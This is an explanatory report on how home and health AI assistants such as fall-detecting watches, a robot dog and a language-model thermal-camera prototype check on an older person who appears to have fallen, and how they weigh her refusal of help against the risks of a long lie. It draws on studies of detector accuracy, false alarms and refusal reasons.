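# When a person who may need emergency help refuses it: how home and health AI assistants should respond

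## The situation and what is at stake

Home and health AI assistants are systems that can talk with a person or sense their state, and some can also contact others on the person's behalf. They include companion robots, wearables, smart speakers, home sensors and health chatbots. When an assistant detects signs of a fall or sudden illness, it can ask the person whether they are all right (a check-in). If it gets no reassuring answer, it can call a neighbour, a relative or an ambulance (escalation). It is harder to decide what the assistant should do when the person answers and seems to need urgent help but refuses it. Adults are generally allowed to refuse help, even unwisely, but the injury or illness behind the emergency can itself cause the refusal.

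Suppose an 82-year-old woman lives alone and takes a blood thinner, which slows clotting and makes any bleeding more dangerous, especially inside the skull. One night, an AI assistant in her home detects that she is lying on the floor and asks whether she is all right. She answers, "I'm fine, don't call anyone."

The assistant has her position, the time, the one sentence she said, and her age and medication if somebody entered them in a profile. It lacks most of what a paramedic would want to know first: whether she fell or lay down on purpose, whether she hit her head, how long she has been there, and whether she can get up. Her five-word sentence also doesn't show whether she has weighed the risk or is too confused to notice it. Ambulance crews hear refusals regularly, but they can at least examine the person before they accept one.

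### What different assistants can do

A health chatbot on her phone has the least power. It receives only what she types or says, and it can only advise. If she closes the app, it can do nothing more.

Some watches can call for help in an emergency. *New Freedom through Medical Devices*, a 2013 survey of 620 people with a Swiss emergency wristwatch, found that 55 had used it to do so, mostly after a fall at home. Newer watches with fall detection can call the emergency services automatically when the wearer lies still and does not respond, though a tap on the screen cancels the call.

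Other systems pass the decision to people. Staff at a monitoring centre receive alarms from a button or a sensor. *Satisfaction and use of personal emergency response systems* (Heinbüchner, Hautzinger and colleagues, 2010) describes how they speak to the subscriber over a two-way link, establish what is wrong, and then choose whether to contact a friend, neighbour or relative, or the emergency services. One service in *Informal Caregivers' Perceptions of Self-Efficacy and Subjective Well-Being When Using Telecare* combined a pendant, motion sensors and a fall detector with a round-the-clock call centre. If the centre could not reach the user, it contacted the family carer or sent an ambulance, the fire service or the police. That procedure does not cover the woman on the floor, because she has responded.

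Some newer prototypes hold the first conversation without any staff. *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (Junca and Junca, 2026) describes a test of a thermal camera and microphone whose clips go to a language model. When the model classifies a clip as a fall, a loudspeaker in the room asks "Are you okay?" *From Companion to Guardian* (Meng, Sandoval and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that asks the same question face to face. It monitors for a sudden drop of the body, prolonged lying, closed eyes and phrases such as "I cannot get up". If no confirmation comes in time, the robot, which has no arms to lift the person, sounds an alarm and sends alerts. If the person says "okay", the episode ends and the robot goes back to being a companion, whatever state the person is in.

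### Two errors and their costs

Besides detection errors, such as missing a fall or reporting one that never happened, an assistant that can escalate can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept a refusal from someone who is too impaired to decide, and leave her without help. Or it can escalate against the wishes of someone who is able to decide, which is an override. The two cases differ in the person's decision-making capacity, which is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. A person shows capacity by understanding the relevant facts, appreciating that they apply to her, reasoning about them and expressing a choice.

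The best evidence on the harm from the first error comes from very old people. Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people aged 91 to 105, mostly in Cambridge, England, for a year or until death, using fall calendars, phone calls and visits. Sixty-six of them fell a total of 265 times, and in 217 of those falls the person was alone. Of the 66, 53 could not get up without help at least once, and 20 spent an hour or more on the floor at least once. An hour is the common threshold for a "long lie", although *Concept of the term long lie* lists studies that set it anywhere from 15 minutes to seven hours.

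In 143 of the falls the person was alone and unable to get up, which is closer to the woman's situation, and 40 of these falls ended in a long lie. The share was at least 42% among people living in the community rather than in sheltered housing or a care home. The woman is about ten years younger than the people in this study, so her chances of avoiding a long lie are probably better. According to *Therapy options for those affected by a long lie after a fall*, one in eight older people who fall report more than an hour on the floor, compared with nearly one in three of Fleming and Brayne's fallers. Still, if she cannot get up and nobody is due until morning, an assistant that accepts her refusal will very likely leave her to a long lie.

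Lying on the floor for a long time can cause harm beyond the injuries from the fall. Pressure on muscle can break it down and release proteins that harm the kidneys, a condition called rhabdomyolysis. *Challenges in the PREHOSPITAL emergency management of geriatric trauma patients* reports that falls are its most common cause in older people, and that 68.9% of older patients who have it develop acute kidney injury in hospital. According to the same review, a long time on the floor or a head injury can also lead to hypothermia, which can impair clotting. In someone taking a blood thinner, this adds to the drug's effect.

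It is harder to say how much of this a prompt call would prevent. Of the 20 people in Cambridge who had a long lie, 12 went into hospital because of a fall during the year and eight had a serious injury, but a serious injury can also cause a long lie. *Falls in Older Adults Requiring Emergency Services* traced 3,159 Americans aged 65 and over whom ambulances took to hospital after a fall, and found that 4.7% died within 30 days and 21.1% within a year. Everyone in the study had received help. The death rates mainly reflect how frail people who fall tend to be, so an assistant should not count these as deaths that a call would avert.

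The second error, overriding a refusal, does a different kind of harm. Most of the patients in *Emergency care for older people living with frailty* had not wanted to go to the emergency department. They feared "never coming home again" or catching something, or they had been before and thought it a waste of time. Most gave in because they were in pain and anxious and the paramedics seemed to know best. The researchers concluded that this "cannot really be seen as a decision at all". An AI assistant that calls for help despite a refusal starts the same process one step earlier, by bringing strangers to the person's door, perhaps in the middle of the night.

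Calling an ambulance against her wishes may also lead her to stop using the assistant. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) reports from earlier interview studies that older adults want to keep the decision in their own hands and to be able to power a system off. In *Understanding how, for whom and under what circumstances telecare can support independence*, a review of 32 studies, Fothergill, Hayes and colleagues (2025) found that people stopped using sensors that were too sensitive or not sensitive enough. If the woman unplugs the device after an ambulance she did not want, it won't detect her next fall, and the override will have harmed the person it was meant to protect. None of these studies measured how often a single unwanted call leads someone to stop using a device, so the size of this risk is a guess.

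The first error can be fatal, while a person usually recovers from the second, but this alone does not justify always calling for help. If most people who refuse are able to decide, always calling would mean making the second error many times for each life-threatening case caught. The case for always calling therefore depends a good deal on who refuses and why.

### Why people do not call, and do not want others to

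Fleming and Brayne followed 110 people, 86 of whom had a call alarm, either a pendant or a bell. In 141 falls, a person with an alarm was alone and unable to get up, and in 113 of them the person did not use the alarm. The 141 falls led to 38 long lies, 37 of them when the person did not use the alarm. Of the 28 falls in which the person did use it, only one or perhaps two led to a long lie.

The 113 out of 141 falls include people who could not call for help as well as people who chose not to, so the figure is not a refusal rate. More than half of the 113 falls (62) happened in care homes and other institutions. Some people could not reach the button. One had a pendant that a power cut had disabled, and another had left hers on the bedside table for the night and lay on the floor until a newspaper delivery. Severe cognitive impairment was the only characteristic that predicted a long lie,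 with odds about eight times as high (though the confidence interval was wide, 2.1 to 31.0), so some people were in no condition to call. Others had the button on them and chose not to press it. One woman said she had not wanted to use it "for fear of being taken into hospital".

Heinbüchner and colleagues isolate that second group fairly well, because they excluded people with severe cognitive impairment and all their participants passed a short memory screen. They interviewed 52 alarm subscribers around Stuttgart, whose average age was 81, almost exactly the woman's age. Fifteen had fallen while alone at home in the previous three months. Thirteen of these spent more than five minutes on the floor, and 11 of the 13 did not press the button. When asked why, eight of the 11 said they wanted to manage by themselves, one was waiting for somebody to come, and one had not thought of the alarm.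 The sample is tiny, and only a fifth of the customers approached took part, but the study is still decent evidence that people with no obvious impairment often choose to stay on the floor for a while and try to get up.

Meng and colleagues cite this study for the claim that people don't use the pendant because they do not want to burden others. That reason is not among the answers the study recorded, but other research supports it well. In *Purchasing and Using Personal Emergency Response Systems (PERS)*, McKenna, Kloseck and colleagues (2015) spoke to 30 Canadian subscribers over 80 who lived alone. One had not pressed her button because her contacts lived half an hour's drive away and she "didn't want to disturb them". In *Knowledge, skills and attitudes of older people and staff about getting up* (Swancutt, Hope and colleagues, 2020), a paramedic said that older people who fall are often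 embarrassed to have called: "they just want to get up".

Another major reason people refuse help is fear of losing their home. Fothergill and colleagues describe older people who don't want anyone to know they have fallen because they expect pressure to move into a care home. This fear has some basis. Of 15 people in the Cambridge study who had a long lie and were not yet in care, eight had moved into care by the end of follow-up. But those moves came after long lies, which calling for help early tends to prevent, and general frailty may explain both the long lies and the moves.

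Cost is a reason to refuse emergency help mainly in the United States. In a YouGov poll, 23% of Americans said they had deliberately not called an ambulance in an emergency because of the cost. Michigan Medicine's *Cost concerns keep older adults from seeking emergency care* reports that 22% of older adults who may have needed an emergency department stayed away because of cost, and that people in their fifties and early sixties were the most likely to do so. The woman, at 82, is less typical of this group. The YouGov poll also found that 91% of those who needed care but could not afford the ambulance still got to hospital, usually by car.

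Earlier false alarms also make some people reluctant to call for help. One daughter told Fleming and Brayne that her mother refused a pendant because it would keep going off by mistake, and often left the kitchen light off for fear of pulling the alarm cord instead. Stroke survivors in *Stroke Survivor and Caregiver Perspectives on Seeking Emergency Medical Care*, published in June 2026, worried about being the "boy who cried wolf", especially when nobody was there to confirm that something was wrong. Many had also misjudged their symptoms, putting the numbness or weakness down to stress and thinking they could sleep it off. One of McKenna's participants took her chest pain for indigestion and waited 24 hours before pressing the button; she had had two heart attacks.

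That last kind of refusal doesn't fit neatly under either of the two errors. A person may be able to decide and still be wrong about the facts, in which case the remedy is to give her the facts. Many of the other reasons are objections to a particular kind of help, so "Don't call anyone" may well mean "don't send me to hospital". Someone who dreads hospital may welcome a neighbour's help, and many calls about falls end without a trip to hospital. Swancutt and colleagues quote a range of 11% to 56%.

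### When the emergency causes the refusal

Several common emergencies affect the brain directly, and each can distort an answer in its own way.

- A head injury can leave a person dazed, drowsy or with no memory of the fall, so that "I'm fine" describes how she felt before it. With a blood thinner, blood may collect inside the skull over hours while she still talks sensibly.
- A stroke can damage speech so that only stock phrases come out, or "no" comes out in place of "yes". It can also leave people unaware that one side of the body has stopped working, and they then deny it sincerely.
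- Low blood sugar, mostly a risk for people on insulin or certain diabetes tablets, causes confusion and irritability. The person may angrily refuse the sugar that would clear her head.
- Low oxygen can dull judgement without causing much distress. Someone short of oxygen may feel calm, even cheerful, and see no reason for fuss.
- An infection can bring on delirium, a sudden confusion in which attention comes and goes. A clear answer now says little about the next half hour, and a delirious person may take helpers for intruders.
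- Alcohol, sedatives and strong painkillers blunt both pain and caution. They also hide other causes, since slurred speech after a few drinks may equally come from a head injury.

An emergency can make a person forget that help is available, even if it doesn't injure the brain. Three of McKenna's participants forgot during a medical emergency that they were wearing an alarm. One of them, who had a heart attack, a fall and then a second heart attack, recalled that "the button didn't even come into my mind". In *Does assistive technology contribute to safety among home-dwelling older adults?*, people with dementia often forgot that they owned an alarm.

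The woman's answer was fluent and relevant, which is evidence against a severe stroke or heavy intoxication but not against early bleeding inside the skull, the possibility that her medication makes most dangerous. An uninjured woman who had slid off the edge of the bed and wanted to get up in her own time would say the same thing.

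## Detecting an emergency and living with false alarms

A sensor has to pick up something that looks like an emergency before an assistant can ask whether the person is all right. Falls are hard to detect accurately because people sit down heavily, drop things and lie on the floor on purpose far more often than they fall. If most alarms are false, most people who answer "I'm fine" are fine, and whoever hears that answer comes to expect it to be true.

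### How detectors reach a verdict

Most wearable fall detectors use an accelerometer, a chip that measures acceleration along three axes. Software combines the three readings into one magnitude, √(x² + y² + z²), which stays near 1 g (the pull of gravity) while the wearer is still. In a typical fall, the magnitude dips as the body drops, spikes on impact and then settles.

The simplest detectors compare this curve with fixed thresholds. *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012) describes one that requires a dip below 0.6 g, a spike within the next second and, two seconds later, a vertical reading of 0.5 g or less, which suggests that the trunk is no longer upright. *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* (Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers trained instead on five features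 of each jolt: the depth of the dip, the height of the spike, how closely the shape matches an average fall, whether rhythmic movement such as walking follows, and how still the wearer is afterwards.

Apple says its watch tries to call for help after a fall only if the wearer has been still for about a minute. This avoids calls for people who get straight up, but it may also prevent a call for someone who spends that minute struggling to get up. Most of the Stuttgart subscribers who didn't press their button wanted to get up by themselves.

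Detectors that monitor a room work without the person wearing anything. Camera software tracks the outline or joints of the body and looks for a change from upright to lying. Cameras can be very accurate, but *TAFALL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that people don't want them in bedrooms and bathrooms, where many falls happen. Radar bounces radio waves off the body instead of taking pictures. Most radar systems look for a sudden loss of height or a burst of speed, but a person bending down, a pet or a falling object can cause either.

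A thermal sensor records a coarse grid of temperatures, in which a person shows up as a warm shape without a face. Li and colleagues built a system that reconstructs the body's posture from an 80 × 62 grid and estimates whether the centre of mass has moved beyond the feet, the point at which a fall becomes hard to avoid.

### Four measures of a detector

A detector that gives a verdict on a stretch of time can be right or wrong in two ways each. A true positive is a fall it catches and a false negative a fall it misses. A false positive is an alarm when nobody fell, and a true negative is ordinary movement that it correctly ignores. The usual measures follow from these counts:

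- Sensitivity = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives), the share of real falls that the detector catches.
- Specificity = true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives), the share of ordinary events that it correctly ignores.
- False alarm rate = false positives ÷ time monitored, for example per day or per month of ordinary living.
- Positive predictive value = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives), the share of alarms that are real.

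Specificity is the most misleading of the four. One classifier that Palmerini and colleagues tested had a specificity of 95.5% but raised 5.23 false alarms an hour. Fifteen people wore a sensor for 12 hours each, and those 180 hours contained 20,783 stretches of signal with a jolt sharp enough for the software to examine, or about 115 an hour. Wrongly flagging 4.5% of those produces just over five false alarms an hour.

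Specificity also depends on how researchers count "ordinary events", and there is no natural way to count the times a person did not fall. *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* (Broadley, Klenk and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 22 studies. Some had divided the recording into windows of fixed length, while one had assumed thirty fall-like events a day. A study that includes the hours when the wearer sat still can report a higher specificity even if the number of false alarms stays the same.

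The same false alarm percentage can mean very different numbers of alarms, depending on how often a system gives a verdict. Li and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 0.00126% from 27 days of use in real rooms. If each verdict covered a minute, that would mean one false alarm every 55 days. If the system gave a verdict on each of the 20 frames it processes per second, it would mean about 22 false verdicts a day, though neighbouring ones would usually merge into a single alarm. The number of false alarms per day or month is therefore a more useful figure for a household to ask for.

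### Why staged falls flatter detectors

Real falls are rare, so researchers have mostly tested detectors on staged ones. Bagalà and colleagues estimated that recording 100 real falls would take about 100,000 days of sensor wear. Asking young volunteers to drop onto a mat is much quicker. But the volunteers know the fall is coming, the mat softens the impact, and they have no reason to grab at furniture or put out a hand. A detection threshold based on their falls may not work for an older person who slides down a wall or lands on her knees.

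In the first systematic check, in 2012, Bagalà and colleagues applied 13 published fall-detection algorithms to 29 real falls, most of them by people with progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare disease resembling Parkinson's that causes frequent falls. Average sensitivity was 57% and average specificity was 83%. Broadley and colleagues report that the averages had been 91% and 99% in the original tests on staged falls. When three patients each wore a sensor for a day, the algorithms raised between 3 and 85 false alarms.

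The best of the 13 algorithms had scored 100% on both measures with staged falls. With real falls, it detected 83% and gave about five false alarms a day. It mainly missed low-impact falls, such as falls onto a bed or against a wall. Adding more conditions to an algorithm tended to make detection worse, because a real fall then had to meet all of them.

These results are old, and they come from simple threshold rules and a small, unusual group of patients. But later tests on real falls have also been disappointing. Palmerini and colleagues cite a wearable device whose manufacturer reported a sensitivity of about 94%; when 18 people used it in ordinary life, it caught 25% of their falls. A pendant worn by 62 nursing home residents caught 19%. Palmerini and colleagues' own best classifier, trained on 143 real falls, caught 81% but raised 0.56 false alarms an hour, or more than one every two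 hours. Stricter settings cut false alarms to 0.06 an hour but lowered sensitivity to 54%. Looser settings caught 95% of falls but raised 5.56 false alarms an hour.

The woman in the running case might have slid off the edge of her bed. A wrist or waist sensor would probably record a fall like that as a weak jolt, if it recorded anything, so a sensor with a view of the floor would be the most likely to detect her.

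### How few alarms are real

A detector can be good by any of these standards and still be wrong nearly every time it goes off. If the woman has one real fall a year, and her detector catches 80% of falls and raises one false alarm a month, she can expect 0.8 true alarms and 12 false ones a year. The positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are real, is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 12), or about 6%. With one false alarm a week, it is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 52), or 1.5%.

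Making a fall detector more sensitive barely raises the share of its alarms that are real. If a person falls once a year and the detector gives one false alarm a month, only one alarm in 13 would be real, even if the detector caught every fall. The share is higher when the detector gives fewer false alarms or the person falls more often. For someone who falls every month, about half of the same detector's alarms would be real.

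| Real falls a year | False alarms | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one a month | 0.8 | 12 | 6% |
| 1 | one a week | 0.8 | 52 | 1.5% |
| 12 | one a month | 9.6 | 12 | 44% |
| 12 | one a week | 9.6 | 52 | 16% |

One fall a year is probably a little high for her, since Broadley and colleagues report that around 45% of people over 80 fall at least once in a given year. "Real" here means only that she fell. Many people who fall get up unhurt, so the share of alarms that call for urgent help is even lower.

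Published predictive values look much better because of the same arithmetic. Palmerini and colleagues report that 54% of their best classifier's alarms were real, but their data had 143 falls and 180 hours of ordinary living, or about one fall every 75 minutes. At the classifier's rate of 0.56 false alarms an hour, someone who wears the sensor for 12 hours a day would have about 2,450 false alarms a year. If that person falls once a year, roughly one alarm in 3,000 would be real.

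### Testing on a continuous recording

Even researchers who use real falls often make the test too easy. They take one window of data from around the known moment of impact and others from quiet periods, then test whether the classifier can distinguish them. At home, the detector has to find falls in continuous data where the moment of impact isn't marked.

In *costream*, Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2025) describe an alternative called streaming evaluation. The software moves a window along the whole recording one second at a time and scores each position between 0 and 1. Each instant takes the highest score of any window that covers it. The detector raises an alarm when that score rises above a chosen threshold, and it merges alarms less than 60 seconds apart because a monitoring centre would treat them as one event. An alarm counts as correct if it overlaps the period from one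 second before the impact to 20 seconds after it.

They compared the two methods using five classifiers and real falls from the same collection that Palmerini and colleagues had used. Both methods ranked the same classifier first overall, but they gave different winners in six of 20 individual comparisons. Much of the disagreement came from classifiers that made errors in bursts. One of them produced about six false verdicts for every alarm a household would have noticed, so the usual test made it look worse than it was.

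More usefully, streaming evaluation measures false alarms per hour and shows how that rate changes with the threshold. The best classifier caught 75% of falls with 0.35 false alarms an hour at its default setting, and 94% with 3.41 at a much lower threshold. Aderinola and colleagues choose between such settings by deciding how much worse a missed fall is than a false alarm. If it is twice as bad, the classifier catches 84% of falls with 0.68 false alarms an hour; if it is ten times as bad, 89% with 1.68.

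That ratio is a judgement about the two errors, made by whoever sets the threshold, long before the woman says anything. The test is still limited because each recording lasts 20 minutes and contains one fall, so it can't show how a detector would perform over an uneventful month. Even 0.35 false alarms an hour is more than eight a day, far more than one a month.

### A language model as the judge

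Junca and Junca's thermal prototype is one way to close that gap. A lightweight program runs all the time and saves a short clip when it detects sound together with movement, or an unusually large movement. The language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, then reviews the clip once. Junca and Junca tested the prototype in October 2026 on two sets of recordings.

In the laboratory set, which is public, six adults aged 27 to 37 staged falls in front of a 32 × 24 thermal sensor. The model detected 69% of the falls by the two people whose recordings were held out for testing, and 67% across all six. It raised no false alarms on 499 clips without a fall, which included people lying on the floor and getting up. These figures exclude falls from a bed. The model missed all 24 of those, and 12 times it mistook someone lying down on the bed for a fall.

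The home set was recorded in one occupied room over eight days, with a sharper 160 × 120 camera and sound. In 76 hours of ordinary living, the system sent 395 clips to the model, which classified none of them as a fall. It detected four of the nine staged falls in the camera's view and none of the 15 in which the person landed out of view.

Two conventional detectors, built for the study from the laboratory data, raised far more false alarms in the home than the model did. The first flags any sudden drop in the height of the warm shape, and the second is a trained classifier. In the laboratory, the first caught 94% of falls and the second caught 100%, both far more than the model. In the home, the first caught seven of the nine visible falls but raised 23.9 false alarms a day, while the second caught six and raised 14.2 a day.

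#### One sentence in the prompt

Most of the model's misses at home came from an instruction in its prompt to treat a person who goes out of view, for instance behind furniture or below the edge of the frame, as not having fallen. The authors had added this after an earlier prompt led the model to report falls it could not see and to count deliberate lie-downs as falls. The instruction stopped those false reports, but the model also applied it to people lying in plain sight along the edge of the frame. In 16 of its 20 misses at home, the model described someone losing balance or collapsing, then answered that there had been no fall.

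After Junca and Junca deleted the sentence, the model detected 83% of the laboratory falls, up from 69%. At home it detected all nine visible falls and 13 of the 15 hidden ones. It still raised no false alarms on the 73 ordinary clips they retested, though it reported both deliberate lie-downs as falls. They advise asking the model only for observations, such as where the person ended up, and putting the policy in ordinary code, which can account for the camera's position.

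The model's sensitivity can also change when nobody edits the prompt. With the same prompt, three successive versions of the model detected 86%, 80% and 69% of the held-out laboratory falls, so a provider's routine update could make an assistant miss more falls without anyone noticing.

#### How far to trust the result

The home result needs caution. Seventy-six hours is too short to tell one false alarm a month from one a week, and the data are statistically compatible with as many as 1.2 a day. The authors also excluded an afternoon of testing in which the model reported a fall after someone dropped behind the bed and came back on all fours. They say the model needs no data from the room, but they had rewritten its prompt after replaying recordings made there. All the falls were staged, and both authors are founders of the company that develops the product. Still, the difference from 14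 or 24 false alarms a day is too large for these problems to explain.

The prompt asks about a collapse, which is a more serious limitation for the woman. The model flagged none of the 22 clips that began with someone already on the floor, and one of those falls led into a simulated long lie of about 20 minutes. If the system missed her collapse, it could go on missing her all night. Junca and Junca recommend asking separately whether someone is on the floor now, and for how long.

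### False calls to the emergency services

When a device can call the emergency services by itself, its false alarms burden other people. Two easily confused features make such calls. Fall detection on a watch responds to a hard fall followed by stillness. Crash detection, which Apple introduced in 2022 on the iPhone 14 and newer watches, responds to a jolt like that of a severe car crash and calls if the user does not react to a 20-second countdown.

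The best-known surge in false calls came from crash detection during the 2022–23 ski season, when phones in the Colorado mountains began registering skiers' falls as car crashes. Summit County's dispatch centre received 111 automatic crash notifications in November, 338 in December and 524 in January, its director told 9News. On one weekend the centre received 71, and MacRumors' *iPhone 14's Car Crash Detection Still Triggering False 911 Calls* reports that none involved an emergency. Pitkin County, which has four ski areas, received 15 to 20 a day.

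The Colorado Sun reported that watch fall detection had brought only "a slow trickle" of calls from skiers. Pitkin County's director said his staff had helped hikers and residents whose watches called after a fall, but that no automated call from the slopes had yet turned out to be a real emergency. The ski counties are therefore poor evidence against fall detection, but they do show how false calls take up responders' time. Summit County's two call-takers looked into every notification, and if the skier didn't pick up, ski patrol went to the coordinates.

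Oregon's accidental emergency calls rose 40% in a year, and a state official tied the latest increase to the emergency SOS feature on Android phones (Foden-Vencil, 2023, *Oregon's 911 system sees 40% jump in accidental calls*).

More recent figures are sparse but suggest improvement. In Green Lake County, Wisconsin, accidental calls from phones' SOS features fell by about 70% between 2023 and 2024, according to Daily Dodge's *GLCSO accidental 911 calls decrease*. The county's chief deputy credits better technology. But in December 2025, Elkhorn Media Group's *Walla Walla smartwatch users* reported a warning from a dispatch centre in Washington State that watches still call by mistake after hard jolts.

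Home assistants could create a much bigger burden if their alarms went straight to emergency services. If 5,000 older residents of a county each had a detector with one false alarm a month, there would be about 164 false alarms a day, nearly ten times the daily rate in Summit County's worst month. To keep false emergency calls down to one a day, the check-in would have to stop more than 99% of these alarms, almost all of them because the person said they were fine.

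### Why "I'm fine" becomes easy to believe

People who hear many false alarms tend to respond less to the next one, an effect known as alarm fatigue. Summit County's director said the calls were threatening to desensitise her dispatchers, according to MacRumors. Bagalà and colleagues say fall detectors fail in practice mainly because monitoring services reject them over false alarms. Palmerini and colleagues warn that users may give up on a detector too. These reports and expectations don't measure slower responses or abandoned devices, but they fit what older people and their families have said about pendants that go off by mistake.

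False alarms can also weaken the check-in, though this is harder to notice. After a year of monthly false alarms, the woman will have told the assistant a dozen times that she is fine, and been right each time. The next time, she may well say it out of habit, before she has tried to move her legs. Her daughter, or an operator who has heard the same reply all week, has good reason to accept it.

Some invented but plausible numbers show how strong that pull is. Suppose everyone with a false alarm answers "I'm fine", and half of those who have really fallen say the same. In the example with one false alarm a month, there would be on average 12 reassurances a year after false alarms and 0.4 after real falls. Someone who believed every reassurance would be right about 97% of the time but would miss half of the falls that the detector caught.

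That 97% is for the average alarm, but in this woman's case the sensor still shows her on the floor. Suppose that five minutes after the alarm, half of the people who fell and said they were fine are still down, compared with one in 50 of those who set off a false alarm. The yearly figures become 0.2 real falls and 0.24 false alarms, so the chance that she has fallen rises from 3% to about 45%, even though her answer is the same. An assistant that keeps checking whether she has got up can therefore judge much better how far to rely on that answer.

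## Asking the person and interpreting the answer

Most devices on sale check on a person by asking one question and starting a countdown. If the person taps a button or says the right word, the check ends; otherwise the device contacts somebody. This is a sensible way to find people who cannot respond, but it gives much less information about someone like the woman on the floor, who responds at once and may be wrong about how she is.

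### What current devices ask and how long they wait

The timings below come from the makers' own pages. Apple, Google and Samsung sell general-purpose watches, and Stride sells an alarm watch linked to its own monitoring team. Garmin's *Turning Incident Detection On and Off* covers a running watch, and its *Incident Detection* covers a bicycle computer.

| Device | Time to answer | What happens without an answer |
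|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch | 30-second countdown, after about a minute without movement | Calls the emergency services and notifies chosen contacts |
| Google Pixel Watch | 60 seconds, after an initial wait of about 30 | Calls the emergency services |
| Samsung Galaxy Watch | 60 seconds | Messages chosen contacts |
| Garmin Forerunner | 15 seconds | Messages chosen contacts |
| Garmin Edge | 30 seconds | Messages chosen contacts |
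| Stride watch | 20 seconds | Calls the monitoring team |

If the wearer lies still and doesn't respond to the alert, an Apple or Google watch will call the emergency services about 90 seconds after the fall. Both watches show the alert on the screen with sound and vibration, and Apple's gets louder so that someone nearby may hear it. On Apple, Google and Samsung watches, the wearer can ask for help immediately or dismiss the alert. None of the three companies describes a later check on someone who has dismissed it.

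An Apple Watch does not automatically call for help while the wearer is moving, even if she is too confused to respond to the screen.

Waiting 60 seconds for an answer instead of 15 hardly matters for a long lie, but it matters much more in a cardiac arrest. Young, Rochon and Mihailidis (2016), in *Exploratory analysis of real personal emergency response call conversations*, cite evidence that survival improves when help arrives within five minutes. A person in cardiac arrest cannot answer, so an assistant can use a short countdown when no one answers and allow more time when someone does.

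Young and colleagues analysed recorded calls to an alarm centre in Toronto, where human operators asked mostly closed questions until they knew enough to act. The operators took an average of 41 seconds to start a response to high-risk calls and 70 seconds for medium-risk ones. That is about as long as a watch's countdown, but the operators used the time to talk with the caller.

A watch's buttons also limit what a person can answer. *Google Pixel Watch can now detect when you fall* (Unadkat and Shi, 2023) describes two choices, "I fell & need help" and "I'm OK". Neither fits if the woman fell but doesn't want help. She would presumably tap "I'm OK", as would someone who had dropped heavily onto a sofa. Apple Watch wearers can say whether they fell when the watch prompts them, but their answer only determines whether the Health app records a fall.

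Spoken answers can be ambiguous too, because "yes" means opposite things after "Are you okay?" and "Do you need help?" An early talking alarm from the Toronto group understood only "yes" and "no". If a stroke has left someone saying one word when she means the other, asking both questions might reveal it, but asking only one won't. A person who answers "yes" to both has either contradicted herself or means that she is unhurt but stuck. Either way, the assistant needs to ask something else.

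### A robot dog with a deadline that only shortens

The four-legged robot that Meng and colleagues built adjusts its countdown to what its camera and microphone pick up. The software looks for four signs: a fall (F), prolonged lying (L), prolonged eye closure (E) and distressed speech (V), such as "I fell" or "I feel dizzy". Each sign counts as 1 while it is active and 0 otherwise. The software combines them into a score with a maximum of 1:

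R = min(1, 0.55F + 0.35L + 0.25E + 0.50V)

The score sets how long the person has to answer "Are you okay?"

- From 0.50 to just under 0.70, the person has 60 seconds.
- From 0.70 to just under 0.90, the person has 40 seconds.
- At 0.90 or above, the person has 20 seconds.

Lying alone or closed eyes alone score less than 0.50, but a separate rule still starts a check with the 60-second window. When another sign appears during the check, the software works out a new deadline and keeps whichever is earlier:

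new deadline = min(current deadline, time now + window for the new score)

A fall by itself scores 0.55, so the robot waits 60 seconds for an answer before sounding the alarm. In the staged trials, the lying sign became active about seven seconds after the fall sign, which raised the score to 0.90 and brought the alarm forward to about 27 seconds after the fall. The deadline is never pushed later, so if nobody has answered, the robot still sounds the alarm on time even though the fall sign expires after 30 seconds.

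The woman might get the full minute. The fall sign requires the middle of the body to drop by 30% of the picture's height within 1.2 seconds, and someone sliding slowly off a bed may not drop that far that fast. The software would then rely on the lying sign alone.

Meng and colleagues set the weights by hand and say that the score is not a calibrated probability. The score also counts related signs separately, although most people who have fallen are also lying down. A person dozing in view of the camera will trigger a check, and if they don't hear the question, the robot will raise the alarm after a minute. Meng and colleagues suggest repeating the question before doing so, and taking account of the time of day and whether the person is on a bed or sofa.

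The tests show little more than that the software follows these rules. In 105 automated trials, the researchers fed ready-made signs directly into the program, and it chose the right score and deadline every time. In another 25 trials, one researcher acted out five situations, five times each, in front of a fixed camera about 1.2 metres away. Neither set measured false alarms in everyday life or how well the camera recognises a fall by anyone else. The researchers showed the reply "okay" working only in video demonstrations, not in the logged trials.

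The system's main weakness in a case like the woman's is how it handles that reply. Signs from the camera can only shorten the wait, so if she got up and walked away without answering, the alarm would still go off. But a single "okay" makes the software delete the fall sign and ignore the lying sign until she gets up, however confused she is. Although this avoids pestering someone resting on a sofa, it could leave her on the floor all night without another check unless a new sign appeared, such as a distress phrase or closed eyes on camera.

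Her actual words could lead to the opposite error. The speech software recognises four commands ("help", "okay", "stop" and "reset"), and "I'm fine, don't call anyone" contains none of them. Under the published rules, the robot would keep counting and raise the alarm even though she had just refused help. Programming the software to recognise more ways of saying "okay" would solve this, but would also give a confused person more ways to end the check.

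### Treating the answer as evidence

An assistant can use the answer to update its estimate of the chance that the person needs emergency care, rather than letting one word end the episode. Suppose the assistant has established that the woman fell, and that 10% of falls like hers need emergency care. It asks what happened. She answers slowly, loses her thread, and says she may have hit her head on the bedside table.

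The strength of this evidence depends on its likelihood ratio. That is the share of people who need emergency care and would show these signs, divided by the share of people who don't need it and would show them anyway. If the shares are 60% and 20%, the ratio is 3. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio:

- Odds before the answer: 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 1/9
- Odds after the answer: 3 × 1/9 = 1/3
- Probability after the answer: (1/3) ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 25%

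The chance that she needs emergency care has risen from 10% to 25%, so she still probably does not need it. These numbers are illustrative, and no study provides a ratio for this combination of signs. The ratio of 3 covers slow, confused speech and a possible head strike together. Giving each its own ratio of 3 and multiplying them would raise the probability to 50%, but that could count the same evidence twice, because a blow to the head may be slowing her speech.

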